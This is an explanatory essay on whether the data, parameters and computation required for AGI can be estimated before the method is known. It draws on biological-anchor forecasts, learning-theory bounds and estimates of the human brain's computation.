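# Can the data, parameters and computation needed for AGI be known before the method is?

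## The question and the quantities it concerns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Some forecasts try to predict when it will arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to build and when a developer could afford that much. Nobody can measure a system that does not exist yet, so these forecasts use a figure from nature, such as the computing power of the human brain or the size of the human genome. Such a figure is usually called a biological anchor.

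Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated how many operations per second transformative AI (TAI) would perform, how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it would contain and how much experience it would have to learn from. Transformative AI means AI with an economic effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that such figures depend on the method, which nobody knows yet. "Method" here includes the system's design, the training goal, the training procedure and the kind of data.

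### Parameters, examples and computation

Developers build most current AI systems by training them. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, contrasts this with ordinary programming, in which a person writes out every step the computer takes. In training, a neural network starts in a random state and receives, say, a million photographs labelled "dog" or "cat". After each one, the training procedure adjusts the network's wiring slightly to make it more likely to label similar pictures correctly.

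Parameters are the numbers that make up this wiring, and large models have billions of them. A training example is a unit of experience that yields one learning signal. For the photograph network, it is a labeled picture. For a language model, it is usually a token (a word or piece of a word), because the model learns by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it.

"Computation" can refer to two easily confused quantities, both measured using floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications or additions. Runtime compute is the number of operations per second (FLOP/s) that a finished system performs while it works. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce the system.

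In a "dense" language model every parameter takes part in processing every token, and for these models one simple rule links the quantities. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, got it by counting. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter accounts for one multiplication and one addition, so 2 operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how a small change to each parameter would have altered the error, and this costs about twice as much, so 4 more. That gives:

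training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In this rule, Kaplan and colleagues leave out the parameters that first turn tokens into numbers, and the computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. This computation stays small as long as the network's width is well above a twelfth of that length in tokens.

A Tamil-language model from October 2026, described in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), shows the rule in use. Its developers had about $4,000 for the main training run, which would buy roughly 7 × 10^20 FLOP. They divided that compute between parameters and data using a ratio from earlier scaling experiments, about 20 tokens per parameter, and arrived at about 2.5 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens. Six times the product of these two numbers is 7.5 × 10^20, close to the budgeted amount. Running the finished model takes 2 operations per parameter per token, or 5 billion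 per token. At four tokens a second, about the speed at which people read, its runtime compute would be 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s.

The total came from a budget and the split from a rule of thumb about one kind of network, not from any measurement of how much there is to know about Tamil. The rule estimates the computation a training run takes, but on its own it gives no information about how capable the resulting model will be. For scale, GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. By 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed over 30 models at the scale of GPT-4, the first to take more than 10^25 FLOP.

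The formula, including its factor of 6, depends on the method. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so *Hugging Carbon* (2026) uses the active parameters in the formula instead of the total. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for its better answers, takes more computation per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to write the answers, another to run a reference copy of the model over them, and the usual 6 operations to learn from them, for a total of about 10 operations per parameter per token.

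### The dispute

Cotra treats all of these quantities as ones that can be estimated now, though only roughly. She begins with runtime compute, because it "feels somewhat more 'fundamental'" to her than the number of parameters and allows comparison across very different designs. From it she estimates parameters, then training examples, then training compute. She recognizes that these quantities are only loosely linked. Deep Blue, the chess computer, did an enormous amount of calculation with few learned parameters, while GShard, a mixture-of-experts model, had many parameters relative to its computation. In the post that released the report, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she also warns that many of the inputs are not known precisely. According to a 2022 summary from the research group Epoch AI, her central question was how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with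 the designs and algorithms of 2020. She then separately reduces the estimate to account for better algorithms in later years.

Yudkowsky rejects the conditional as well as the numbers. He expects the estimates to be wildly inapplicable to "whatever method is actually first used to produce AGI". The first AGI might contain a large component that is not a neural network, in which case a parameter count may not describe it. He does not think the discount helps, because it assumes that researchers will follow the 2020 route with less computation, whereas he expects them to take another route that uses computation differently. The discount's usefulness therefore depends largely on which route they take.

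He points out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He asks why operations per second should be any better. One answer is that operations are more directly relevant, since a machine that performs too few of them cannot finish the task. But we can infer a machine's requirements from a measurement of the brain only if the two use the resource in similar ways, and we don't know whether they do.

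### Hardware, knowledge and the exchange rate between them

The objection rests on a picture with three factors. Yudkowsky introduces this picture in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a series of imagined conversations, during one set in 1988 between himself and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The real Moravec had estimated from the retina that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would match this by 2010 or so, and he expected human-level AI at about the same time. The hardware projection was very good, since by Yudkowsky's account supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with them.

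On Yudkowsky's account the date depends on:

- the hardware available at time *t*, call it *H(t)*;
- the knowledge available about how to build minds, *K(t)*;
- the hardware required by builders who have a given amount of knowledge, *R(K)*.

AGI becomes possible at the first moment when *H(t)* is at least *R(K(t))*. Moravec had a graph of *H*, but for *R* he used the brain's figure as though it were a constant. Yudkowsky objects that the brain is only a single data point about what evolution's design uses, and that nobody has a graph of *K* or of *R*. He does claim that the requirement falls as knowledge accumulates, while the hardware improves, so the two lines must cross at some point, but he denies that anyone can say when.

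In the dialogue, Moravec replies that hardware improves exponentially, so even a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about ten years. This is a strength of the approach, and it lets forecasters tolerate such rough inputs. But it relies on the error being no worse than a thousandfold. If available computation doubles every year, an error of a factor of 10^12 moves the date by forty years, and the evidence from the retina doesn't rule out an error that large.

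Evidence since then partly supports each side. In February 2026, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, compared Cotra's inputs with what had happened. Her projections of spending and chip prices had held up fairly well. Her least accurate input was the rate of algorithmic progress, which is a matter of knowledge. But Alexander also found that no paradigm change of the sort Yudkowsky expected had occurred, and that one could still measure the algorithmic improvements as multiples of computation.

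### How the requirements of one task vary with the method

Addition is a good test case because we understand the task completely. Suppose a system has to add any two numbers from 000 to 999.

A lookup table stores the answer to every possible question. There are 1,000 × 1,000 ordered pairs of numbers, so the table needs 1,000,000 entries. A learner that fills it from experience needs as many examples, because it can't use one entry to work out another. If the learner knows that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter, it needs only 500,500 examples.

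A learner that works column by column from the right, as children do at school, has to know which digit to write and what to carry for each combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. That makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. At most 200 well-chosen sums, written out with their carries, cover them all. Fewer might be enough, since each sum shows three columns, but never fewer than 67. If the sums were drawn at random, it would take about 550 on average to show every case, so the amount of data needed also depends on how the sums are chosen, which is part of the method.

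A programmer who writes the rule down needs no examples at all. (The programmer did once go to school, of course, so somebody paid for the knowledge at some point. The machine did not.)

The gap widens as the numbers get longer. For ten-digit numbers the table needs 10^20 entries, while the column learner still has only 200 cases to master. The column method needs much less storage and teaching but more computation when it runs, because working through ten columns takes ten steps and looking up an entry takes one.

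Real neural networks show the same spread. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest for the smallest transformer, the standard design for language models, that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. It began when he gave the same instruction to two AI coding agents, and one produced a network of 6,080 parameters while the other produced one of 1,644. By October 2026, an AI research agent had built one with 5 parameters that got all 10,010 test sums right, as Ganesan (2026) reports in *Infinity Machine*. Such a contest has to separate trained networks from those whose makers set the parameters by hand, because a hand-set network shows only that the design can represent addition. People can also disagree about what counts as a parameter, and Ganesan lists an earlier record of 6 as disputed. Still, the count fell from 6,080 to 5 while the task stayed the same.

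Data requirements can shift in the same way. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) studies networks trained to find the remainder when the sum of many numbers is divided by another number. In most settings, a new training method matched or beat the previous one while using a tenth as many examples.

This shows that the number of examples needed to learn addition can't be stated without specifying the learner. The requirements for AGI may not fall by similar factors, because addition has a short, exact rule and much of what people know may have no such rule.

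### Three senses of "known in advance"

People who argue about whether a requirement can be known beforehand often have different sorts of knowledge in mind.

The most demanding is a figure, meaning a single number, perhaps with a modest margin of error. For the column learner the figure is 200 cases, and one can work it out before learning begins, but only after choosing the method.

Giving a probability distribution requires less knowledge than giving a single figure. Someone who did not know which of the three adders would turn up could still divide their confidence among 0, 200 and 1,000,000 examples. Cotra's result is a distribution that spreads probability over many orders of magnitude of training compute and reserves 10% for the possibility that every biological anchor is too low. A distribution expresses its maker's uncertainty, but it is only as good as the list of possibilities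 it is based on. Yudkowsky's objection also applies to distributions. He rejects the brain-based figure even as the midpoint of a wide range, because widening the range does not correct a midpoint chosen for bad reasons.

An upper bound is much easier to establish than a lower bound, because it takes only one method that works. The lookup table proves that a million examples suffice for three-digit addition, even if later methods need fewer. A lower bound has to hold for every method, including those nobody has invented, and the programmer, who uses no examples, shows that the lower bound on examples for addition is zero. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends Cotra's work as providing a bound, usually called a "soft upper bound", meaning a figure that would probably be enough, though less may do. It is "soft" because nobody has yet shown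 that a brain-sized network trained by the methods of 2020 would work, whereas we know that the lookup table does.

### Which target?

Some of the uncertainty comes from the target rather than the method, because "AGI" covers a range of systems and writers in this debate have different ones in mind. Cotra's transformative model is a single system whose many copies would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky writes about what he calls PASTA, AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Moravec wanted a machine to match a human mind.

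These could differ greatly in what they require, even after a developer had settled on a method. Cotra thought it likely that networks trained on brief tasks, with techniques close to those of 2020, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable work. Her main example was answering customer service calls. But she thought a transformative effect might require the ability to make decisions that can't be judged for years, which would be far more expensive to train.

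Biological anchors don't help much in choosing between the targets. In its summary, Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same anchors under a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. That seems right, because the human brain provides the same measurements whether the machine is meant to answer phones or run a laboratory.

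## What learning theory fixes for every method

Learning theory is the branch of computer science that proves theorems about learning. Some of its results apply to every method, and several concern how many examples a learner needs, how large it must be and how long it must compute.

### How many examples are enough

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses papayas to introduce the standard model of learning. Someone wants to predict from a papaya's color and softness whether it will taste good. Before tasting any, they decide to consider only rules of a certain kind, such as "tasty if the color and the softness both lie within certain ranges". This set of candidate rules is the hypothesis class, *H*. They then taste a few papayas, each of which is an example, and choose a rule from *H* that fits all of them.

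If the class is finite, this many examples are enough:

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here |H| is the number of rules in the class, ln is the natural logarithm, ε is the error rate we will tolerate on new papayas, and δ is the risk we accept of drawing a misleading sample. If ε and δ are both 0.01, the learner has at least a 99% chance of finding a rule that is right on at least 99% of new papayas. This guarantee assumes that some rule in the class is perfectly correct and that all the papayas, tasted and untasted, come independently from the same source.

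In the proof, a rule is bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction ε of papayas. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it agrees with all *m* examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them agrees with all *m* examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

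We can try the formula on three-digit addition. The column learner has 200 cases to fill in, each with one of ten digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so it chooses among 20^200 possible rules. With ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 60,000 sums. The lookup table has a million entries with 1,999 possible answers each, and the formula gives about 760 million sums. Only the class differs between the two calculations. If the sums are random, both figures are far higher than necessary. On average, about 550 sums cover all the column learner's cases, and fewer than 5 million fill in 99% of the table.

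Suppose a learner can be described completely in 6 × 10^9 bits, about the length of the human genome at two bits per letter. There are 2^(6 × 10^9) descriptions of that length, and the natural logarithm of this number is 4.2 × 10^9. The δ term adds only 4.6, and dividing the sum by 0.01 gives about 4 × 10^11 examples. A network with 3 × 10^14 parameters of 16 bits each takes 4.8 × 10^15 bits to describe, so the formula gives about 3 × 10^17 examples, or some 1,100 per parameter. The Tamil model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, but it did not have to predict 99% of tokens correctly.

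These numbers are enough even in the worst case, and a learner may need far fewer. The proof covers the hardest source of examples and a learner that picks the worst of the rules that fit. It also adds up the risks from all the bad rules, which overestimates the total risk when the same sample can make more than one of them look good.

The numbers also depend on choices unrelated to the task. Storing the network's parameters at 64 bits instead of 16 would quadruple the figure, although the network might behave almost identically. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David themselves regard this dependence on the number format as a defect of the estimate.

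The condition that some rule is perfectly correct is doubtful for anything as complicated as the world. Without it, the sufficient number of examples rises to 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², or about 8 × 10^13 for the 6 × 10^9-bit learner, and the guarantee is only that the learner comes within one percentage point of the best rule in its class, however poor that rule is. What counts as an example also matters, because a genome describes a learner rather than finished knowledge, so a single test of how good a genome is might take a whole childhood.

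### The least that any learner needs

The formula gives an upper bound. The corresponding lower bound depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "tasty if softer than some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. Some of these rules label a given papaya tasty and others don't, but none labels the firmer of two papayas tasty and the softer one not. The rules with ranges for color and softness have a VC dimension of 4.

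Suppose a class of rules can label some set of 1,000 cases in every possible way, and a learner has seen the labels of 500 of them. For each of the other 500, some rules that fit the labels so far give yes and others give no, so the examples don't help. The size of the largest set that a class can label in every possible way is its VC dimension, *d*. For this reason, any learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to *d*/ε to reliably keep its error rate below ε on every problem in the class.

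This lower bound holds for all learning algorithms, but it concerns the hardest problem in a given class and changes with the class. It is also hard to guess from a learner's size. A class of a million thresholds has a VC dimension of 1. By contrast, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a class built from sine waves that has one adjustable parameter and an infinite VC dimension, so no number of examples guarantees that a learner will learn it. Forecasts that go from parameters to examples, such as Cotra's, therefore have to get the link between the two from experiments with a particular kind of network.

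The textbook proves that useful learning is impossible if the class includes every possible rule, so the dependence on the class can't be removed that way. For any learner that has seen fewer than half of all possible cases, there is a problem that some rule solves perfectly but on which the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate of 12.5% or more. A learner that rules nothing out can do little better than memorize the cases it has seen.

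The best-known result of this kind is the no-free-lunch theorem, from Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains it with bowls of oatmeal. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether the earlier bowls were. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Each method gets all three days right in one history, makes one mistake in three histories, makes two in another three, and gets all three days wrong in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is right half the time, even one that predicts a change whenever the oatmeal has stayed the same.

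The weak point of the no-free-lunch theorem is that it gives all histories equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because in such a world the past has no bearing on the future. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) adds that nearly all possible strings of data have no pattern that would let them be compressed. If real data do have patterns, a general preference for simple explanations can work well on many problems. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a general learner, but it does show that every fixed procedure for turning data into conclusions has some built-in bias, and the number of examples it needs depends on how well that bias suits the world.

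### A universal predictor

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, made the preference for simplicity exact by using what we now call Kolmogorov complexity, *K*. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million nines have a very low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits have a high one because the program has to contain the digits.

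Solomonoff's predictor starts by giving a weight of about 2^(−K) to every environment that a program could generate, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of about a thousandth, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long gets about a millionth. As data come in, environments that fit the data badly lose weight relative to the rest.

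The simplest case is an environment with no randomness that produces a string of zeros and ones. Suppose the predictor always predicts the digit backed by most of the remaining weight. Whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of that weight was on the wrong digit and is removed. The true environment starts with weight 2^(−K) and is never removed, so the predictor makes only about *K* mistakes, however long it runs. For random environments, the total squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities is similarly at most proportional to *K*, a result that *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) states in modern form.

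This bound comes closer than the earlier ones to a figure that doesn't depend on the method, because the only class it assumes is "everything computable". If the shortest description of an environment were 6 × 10^9 bits long, the predictor would make at most about 6 billion mistakes ever. The bound doesn't determine when those mistakes would happen. An environment may behave one way for a trillion steps and then change, so the total doesn't give us a number of examples after which learning is finished.

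The length of a program still depends on the choice of language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that for any string, however complicated, one can design a universal computer on which its complexity is 1. A string's complexity differs between reasonable languages by at most the length of a translation program, which is usually small, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

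A greater difficulty is that no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because its weights cannot all be computed. Li and Teng ask how much of the guarantee still holds for a predictor that only approximates it, as a trained network might. Suppose the approximation's total prediction loss, averaged over environments by their weights, is within η bits of the ideal. In a particular environment of complexity *K*, its extra error can still be of the order of η × 2^K. At a complexity of 100 bits, 2^K is about 10^30, so even a tiny η can leave no useful guarantee. The weighted average of the extra error, however, is only of the order of η. A network could do well on common kinds of problems and fail badly on a rare one, which is how Li and Teng explain the contrast between strong benchmark results and poor performance in unusual settings.

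### How complex a predictor must be

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no simple, computable predictor can be very general. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*. Learning a sequence here means only that the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it, however much data and computation that takes.

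For any predictor, he constructs a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction, so the predictor gets every symbol of the resulting sequence wrong. This program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so the sequence is only about as complex as the predictor. Any program that can predict all sequences of a given complexity must therefore be about as complex as they are.

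This sets a minimum size only for predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity. If that complexity is 6 × 10^9 bits, the predictor would have to contain about 6 × 10^9 bits, or 375 million parameters of 16 bits each. A simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself, such as a long random string that repeats forever, because it only has to detect the repetition.

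The sequences that require complex predictors are also extremely slow to compute. Legg showed that one short, fixed program can learn any sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute once *n* is large enough. After seeing *n* symbols, the program runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, and uses the first that fits those symbols to predict the next. The minimum size of a predictor for these sequences is therefore a small constant, but the search takes far more computation. After 100 symbols it takes about 6 × 10^60 steps, whereas training GPT-4 took roughly 10^25 operations.

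Very general predictors of this kind exist, but Legg also found that beyond some level of complexity, which he puts in the order of 1,000 bits, no proof in a given formal system can show that a particular program is one of them. He concluded that developing them must at some point become mainly experimental. This favors Yudkowsky's view that builders have to find the method before they can state its requirements, although the result concerns proofs of generality and doesn't exclude reasonable estimates.

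### Why there is no figure for AGI

To get a number from Solomonoff's or Legg's result, we'd need to know the complexity of the environment an AGI has to work in, and no general procedure can compute that. The length of any program that reproduces some data is an upper bound on the data's complexity, but a shorter program may exist. If the known program is above a certain length, nobody can prove that it's the shortest.

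Nobody has specified the environment, either. It could be the text on the internet, the physical world as seen through a camera, or a company with its staff and customers. An AGI has to do the work people do, which doesn't require predicting everything in any of these environments. Much of the detail in a video of an office, for example, is irrelevant to the work.

The answer also depends on what the learner already has. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* defines conditional complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces something when given other information. A long, complicated passage repeated many times has high complexity by itself, but almost none for a program that is given one copy of the passage. Likewise, how much an AGI must learn depends on how much its builders put in, which is part of the method.

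### Trading examples for computation

The number of examples a learner needs also depends on how much it can compute. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum post by a pseudonymous AI researcher, disputes Yudkowsky's old claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. The post distinguishes between what follows from the data in principle and what a machine can work out from them in a reasonable time. If someone with three siblings mentions only a brother and a sister, no amount of computation will reveal whether the third is a boy. In other cases the data determine the answer, but extracting it would take longer than the age of the universe. One commenter read Yudkowsky's claim as describing an ideal machine with unlimited computation. On that reading, he could be right about what follows from the data,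 and the post could still be right about what any machine that can be built could work out.

*Computational Sample Complexity* (Decatur, Goldreich and Ron, 1997) makes the trade-off between data and computation precise. It constructs problems in which a secret key determines the answers. Without the key, the answers look random to any learner with limited time, but a few of the examples reveal small pieces of the key. If the key has 128 bits, a learner with unlimited time could test all 3 × 10^38 possible keys against its examples. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining keys, so little more than 128 examples would identify the right one. A learner with limited time needs more examples, because it must collect enough of the rare ones that reveal pieces of the key. The gap between the numbers of examples the two learners need can follow almost any polynomial, if one-way functions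 exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist.

Such problems are artificial, but the same pattern seems to occur in ordinary ones. Decatur and colleagues mention rules with a few alternatives, such as "tasty if soft and yellow, or if small and fragrant". With three alternatives and 100 features, a few hundred examples are enough in principle, up to a constant factor. The usual fast algorithm searches a larger class of rules and needs on the order of a million, though nobody had proved that every fast algorithm needs that many. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013) later gave the first natural problem for which extra examples provably reduce the computation needed, if a widely believed conjecture about logic puzzles holds.

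Extra data can save an enormous amount of computation. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, hide the solution to a logic puzzle with *n* unknowns in the answers a learner is given. One useful example contains the whole puzzle, so a learner with unlimited time can solve it by brute force from that example alone. For 100 unknowns, this takes up to about 10^30 attempts. A learner with several hundred examples can read the solution directly from the answers. In a refined version of the problem, a constant factor more data turns an exponentially long computation into a quick one, under a stronger but standard assumption about how hard such puzzles are.

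This is consistent with the rule that training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. Under that rule more data always takes more computation, but the rule describes a single method. The theorems compare different methods for the same problem, and with more examples, a method that needs less computation may become available. Computation can also replace data. Another commenter on the forum post gives the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which started from the rules of Go and chess and made its own examples by playing against itself. An estimate of how much data AGI needs must therefore include a compute budget, and vice versa.

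### The floors that remain

Some requirements hold for every method. If a learner has to pick out one of 2^B equally likely possibilities, it needs *B* bits of information from somewhere. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 provides at most about 17. A learner that had to acquire 6 × 10^9 bits entirely from text would need at least 360 million tokens, which is less than 1% of the 50 billion in the Tamil model's training data.

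Even this low figure holds only if the learner must acquire all those bits from its examples. If its builders supply half of them, the floor halves, and if they supply all of them, as the programmer did for addition, it falls to zero. Floors on computation are less well established. Reading each example takes at least one operation, but the stronger bounds in this area rest on unproved conjectures, such as that P differs from NP, which means roughly that some puzzles are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check.

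A forecaster may still have good reason to think that AGI will take vastly more data and computation than these minimums, but the evidence would have to come from particular learners, whether brains or existing networks.

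## Estimating computation per second from the brain

The human brain can do everything we would ask of an AGI, so forecasters have usually started by estimating how much computation it performs per second. Neurons don't multiply floating-point numbers, so forecasters can't count the brain's operations directly and instead estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do the same work. The estimate depends on which biological details the computer has to reproduce.

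### Scaling up from the retina

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recounts three estimates he made over about 25 years. In the early 1970s he worked on computer vision with a machine that performed about a million operations per second, far too few even for basic stereo vision in real time. He compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and concluded that matching the brain would take about 10^12 operations per second. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field needed only some theoretical breakthroughs.

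For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Researchers understood it fairly well and had written robot vision programs that did something similar. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) gives the calculation. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes 10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second.

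To get from the retina to the whole brain, Moravec had to decide what to scale by. By his own account, he used the number of neurons in 1988 and arrived at 10^13 calculations per second, which *The Universal Robot* equates to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. Ten years later he used volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so the estimate rose to 10^14. The later book also gives neuron counts, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain. Scaling by those would give a factor of only 1,000 and a total of 10^12.

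Moravec also assumed that the retina's job is to detect edges and movement. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, objects that it does much more. It can anticipate motion, adapt to different lighting and signal when something expected fails to appear. Moravec recognized that his 1998 figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, probably too few to simulate a cell that can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He assumed an efficient program that reproduces what a thousand neurons do together without simulating each one.

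Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec expects strong AI around 2010, but the real Moravec's dates are less clear. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second around 2010, and $10,000 computers to take until 2020 or 2030. According to the Social Science Research Council's description of *Mind Children*, he expected machines to equal humans within forty years, which would mean about 2028.

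### Counting connections

The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his estimate on the brain's connections rather than the retina. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed around 2023. He called the estimate conservatively high, and *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his later book, uses 10^16.

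The 200 is the least certain of Kurzweil's three numbers. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so he in effect assumed that every connection always works at top speed. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. If a connection needs calculation only when a signal arrives, Kurzweil's 10^14 connections need only 10^13 to 10^14 calculations per second. If something important happens in the connection between signals, a computer may have to update it many times a second, and Kurzweil's higher figure could be right or even too low.

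Kurzweil considered hardware necessary but not sufficient. The route to the software that he found most compelling was to scan a brain and copy its design. The estimate of the brain's computation per second would be directly relevant to a machine built that way, since the machine would work in much the same way as the brain.

### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough study of the question is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform. His examples include writing code to solve a complex software problem within an hour and getting a perfect score in the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours.

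The estimate is therefore an upper bound on the computation needed. Carlsmith compares the method to counting the bricks in the only existing bridge, since a better design might need far fewer bricks.

His methods gave these ranges:

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Model the signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scale up Moravec's figure for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
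| Scale up neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Scale up neural networks that classify images | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Apply physical limits to the brain's energy supply | at most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Compare communication in brains and computers | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith gives most weight to the first. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections that carry signals between neurons. Each synapse carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal on the receiving neuron, which gives the range in the table. Computing when each neuron fires adds about the same amount of computation, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons.

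Carlsmith's estimate depends on the judgement that a process inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals the cell sends. He therefore adds little for the brain's many other chemical and electrical processes, because he considers them slower, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant to the tasks. He expects learning to fit within the same range, but he is less sure of that. If these judgements are wrong, the error could be very large. Researchers trained a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron in detail, and running one such network for every neuron in the brain could need about 10^21 FLOP/s.

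The second method takes the computation needed to imitate a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, and scales it up to the whole brain. For the retina, the choice of program matters even more than the choice of scaling factor. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. For vision, Carlsmith used an image classifier that takes 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second people can recognize. In his middle case, he assumes that the visual cortex spends 1% of its capacity on this sort of task, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's capacity, and that truly human-level classification takes 100 times as much computation as the network used. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, though he describes these inputs as "very made-up".

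The energy method relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. This minimum limits how many ordinary floating-point operations per second even an ideal computer could perform on the brain's 20 watts. A computer might need more operations than this limit to match the brain, because the brain need not work by erasing bits in this way.

The two communication estimates differ. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, guessed that the brain moves information no faster than a V100, a graphics chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts counted signals crossing synapses and multiplied the count by the usual ratio of computation to communication in supercomputers. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

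He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. These are personal probabilities, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low figures.

The experts also started from different assumptions. Some began with simple models of neurons that had worked and wanted evidence that more detail was necessary, while others began with the full complexity of the cell and wanted evidence that anything could be left out. Neuroscientists could not settle the matter. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but in 2020 nobody had a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. Better data might not have been enough. When Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording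 applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything, they still could not work out how it processes information.

### From the brain to a model

Cotra used an estimate of about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and raised it to about 10^16 for a transformative model. Scott Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* explains the increase as a tenfold penalty for AI compared with nature. Part of the evidence came from comparing AI systems with animals that have similar computing power. For example, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program uses about as much runtime compute as a honeybee and seemed to Cotra about equally impressive. Alexander said he had no idea what this meant, since bees and the program do such different things.

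The evidence could also support a downward adjustment. The forum post *How does bee learning compare with machine learning* compared how well bees and image classifiers learn categories from a few examples. One commenter thought the comparison favored the classifiers, but still made a "wild" guess that a transformative model would need a twentieth as much computation as a human. That would be 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 1/200 of Cotra's figure.

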